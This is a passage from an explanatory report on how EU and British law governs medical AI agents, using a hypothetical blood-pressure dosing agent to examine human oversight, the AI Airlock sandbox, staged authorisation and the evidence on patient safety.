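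In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making the device rules the primary framework for medical AI by moving devices to the second list, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* reports that the European Parliament supported the same move in March 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted devices to remain subject to both laws, and its position prevailed in July. The proposal is still pending because it is part of a separate revision of the device rules.

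Manufacturers support the move. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, their trade association, MedTech Europe, gives the example of software that helps detect cancer in tissue samples. The maker already has to prove that the software works and monitor it after sale, so MedTech Europe argues that a separate assessment of the AI would duplicate that work without making patients safer. This argument is reasonable for risk management and monitoring, where the two laws overlap considerably, but weaker for human oversight, because the device rules contain no equally explicit duty.

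The July regulation offers a possible solution. It moved machinery to the second list but required the Commission to add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. If lawmakers do the same for medical devices, the blood pressure agent might need one assessment instead of two and still have to allow effective oversight. If they move devices without such a deadline, the oversight duty could disappear for years.

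The Commission also proposed relaxing Rule 11, which could move some software to a lower class. An agent that dropped to class I would generally not need a notified body, and it would no longer be high-risk under the AI Act.

Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. The Council adopted its own position on 8 December. The same day, the German testing association TÜV-Verband warned in *Medizinprodukte* that the Council's position would mean fewer independent tests and weaker safety requirements for AI. TÜV-Verband's members earn money from such tests, and MedTech Europe's members would save money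 if there were fewer tests. The changes cannot become law until Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

### Overseeing an agent between reviews

The AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems "during the period in which they are in use". The person responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves strangely, remain aware of automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The blood pressure agent changes doses on days when no clinician is looking, so it is unclear whether anyone can oversee it as the Act requires.

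One view is that the law can accommodate such an agent. The Act requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it does not generally require approval before the system acts. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers did not impose a similar rule on medical AI. The Act also allows some products to change, because makers can have certain future changes assessed in advance, much as they can with the FDA.

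One objection to these rules is that they assume a well-defined tool with a stable purpose. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, reviewed 21 articles on systems in which several agents share the work. They argue that accountability rules usually trace a decision to a particular person or tool, which is difficult when no single person or program controls the result. They also warn that oversight can become a formality. For example, a nurse may have the authority to stop the blood pressure agent but no practical way to know when she should.

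The power to reverse an output has limits too. A clinician can cancel an order for 10 mg of amlodipine but cannot undo the effect of a tablet the patient has already swallowed. How often someone reviews the agent's decisions therefore matters a great deal. Suppose an agent makes dose changes evenly through the week, a nurse checks them all once a week, and a dangerous dose makes a patient faint two days after the change. The nurse will be too late in five cases out of seven. If she checks every day, she will see every change in time.

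Even daily checks help only if the nurse recognises the error, and experiments suggest that clinicians miss many. A maker could rely less on her by combining review with guardrails. The agent might change only one drug at a time, refuse to raise a dose after any low reading, and call a nurse immediately if the patient reports dizziness. Xie and colleagues describe a similar proposal from the literature, in which agents handle routine tasks alone and need approval for critical ones, but their review contains no trial of it.

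The German clinicians whom Mache and colleagues interviewed expected to remain responsible for actions they had handed over to an agent, and thought that meaningful control depended on how their organisation arranged the work. The AI Act partly reflects this by requiring the hospital to give its overseers training, authority and support. But the Act sets no maximum workload. A hospital could give one overseer an hour a day to cover 5,000 patients, less than a second for each, and a regulator or court would have to decide whether such oversight was effective.

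The law can therefore accommodate the blood pressure agent if its maker keeps its task narrow and someone reviews its decisions before most errors can cause harm. The same duty seems much harder to apply to an agent that could choose its own tools and treat any condition, because its maker could not list all the foreseeable risks and its overseer would not know what normal behaviour looked like.

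### Britain's device rules and the AI Airlock

British device rules derive from older European directives and predate most medical AI. Makers of low-risk (class I) devices can declare their own products compliant. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare found that many AI products reach the market this way, leaving regulators with little information about their risks and benefits, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The blood pressure agent might reach British patients on its maker's own declaration, depending on how the maker described it, but in the EU it would need a notified body's certificate.

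The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) launched a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock in 2024 to learn how to regulate such products. To enter, a company needs a product that could benefit patients and the health service, takes a new approach, and raises a regulatory problem that is ready to be studied. The company and the regulator then test possible solutions using simulations, existing data or a real clinical setting. Unlike Utah's sandbox, the Airlock does not exempt products from the usual rules, so the company must still meet the device requirements before selling its product.

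The MHRA chose five technologies for the pilot. One, AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, used a language model with retrieval to answer doctors' questions from national clinical guidelines. Another, from Philips, used a language model to draft the summary at the end of a radiology report. Both can invent facts, and the pilot examined how makers could detect such errors and report them to the regulator. A second group of products, chosen in 2025, included AI note-taking and support for people being treated for obesity.

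None of the five pilot products changed a patient's treatment by itself. The pilot's lessons about invented facts would help assess the blood pressure agent's messages, but would be much less useful for assessing whether it adjusts doses safely over several months. To assess dosing safety, the Airlock would have to test an agent that takes repeated actions, perhaps first in silent mode.

The pilot also included a service from the company Newton's Tree that monitors AI products in British hospitals. The company's chief executive, Haris Shuaib, says performance can change once a system is in routine use. This is a useful observation from real deployments, but the company sells monitoring and gives no figures.

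### The National Commission's recommendations

The MHRA set up the National Commission in September 2025 as an independent advisory body. It published its recommendations a year later, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises the main ones:

- The MHRA should authorise new AI models in stages, like learner drivers with L-plates. Each would start under close supervision and tight guardrails, and receive fuller authorisation after performing safely in real use.
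- Monitoring should continue for as long as a product is in use.
- The public should be able to look up safety information on each AI device, including adverse incidents.
- The MHRA should have stronger powers of enforcement.

HTN reports that these powers would include fines. The Commission also wants contracts to specify which risks the maker controls and which the hospital controls, so that front-line staff do not carry all the responsibility. Patients should have a way to seek redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard.

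The L-plate scheme applies staged autonomy nationally. The blood pressure agent might start in a few clinics that can monitor it well, with a doctor approving each change. The MHRA could publish pass marks before the first patient enrols, which Utah did not do for Doctronic. Choosing well-prepared clinics would protect the first patients, but good results there might not carry over to a clinic with fewer staff.

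The Commission's research supports human oversight as a condition of public trust. The Health Foundation, a charity, held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Participants put accuracy first and saw human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. Their views are relevant to whether patients will accept an agent, but they are not proof that human oversight makes it more accurate.

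These recommendations are not yet binding. According to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the government will publish a response from all the departments and bodies involved. Jennifer Dixon, the Health Foundation's chief executive, thinks the real test is whether the National Health Service (NHS) has the staff, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

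### Health service and World Health Organization guidance

England already has two mandatory safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for its makers and DCB0160 for hospitals and other organisations that use it. Both require the organisation to keep a log of hazards and appoint a clinician to oversee safety. The standards cover health software in general, so they also apply to agents. A clinic using the blood pressure agent might record the hazard that a patient's wife uses the same monitor and the agent raises his dose because of her readings. The clinic could reduce this risk by having the agent ask the patient whether any unusual reading is his own.

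The MHRA has also published guidance on ambient voice tools, which record a consultation and turn it into notes. HTN reports that tools intended solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices under the current rules. NHS England's 2025 guidance was stricter and treated summarising by generative AI as likely to make a product a medical device. The new position depends on a clinician reviewing the output, so a maker could no longer rely on it if its tool sent the letters or ordered the tests mentioned in them.

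In 2024, the World Health Organization issued guidance on large multimodal models, which are generative systems that can handle several kinds of input, such as text and images. The guidance recommends that governments assign a regulator to assess and approve these models for health care, and that independent experts audit widely used models after release. Such audits would suit agents well, but the guidance is advisory and deals mainly with what models generate rather than with systems that carry out a series of actions.

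### Evidence that the rules protect patients

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to medical devices until 2028, so their enforcement cannot yet have prevented any harm. Some makers may have added logs or stop controls in preparation, but these design changes would not prove that patients are safer. The British recommendations are at an even earlier stage.

The European device rules have been in force for longer, and their certificate requirement may have kept some unsafe agents off the market or led makers to restrict them. This benefit is hard to measure because a product that never reaches patients has no outcomes to count. The rules may also have left some patients without an agent that would have controlled their blood pressure, and this harm is equally hard to measure.

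HTN reports that 73% of respondents in the National Commission's research disagreed that the current British framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance. This is evidence of low confidence among people who chose to comment, but it does not measure how often AI has harmed patients.

Staged authorisation would let Britain collect better evidence. The MHRA could phase in the new monitoring requirements across hospitals in random order. For the blood pressure agent, researchers could then count the days between a dangerous dose and its correction, and the patients who fainted or went to hospital in the meantime.
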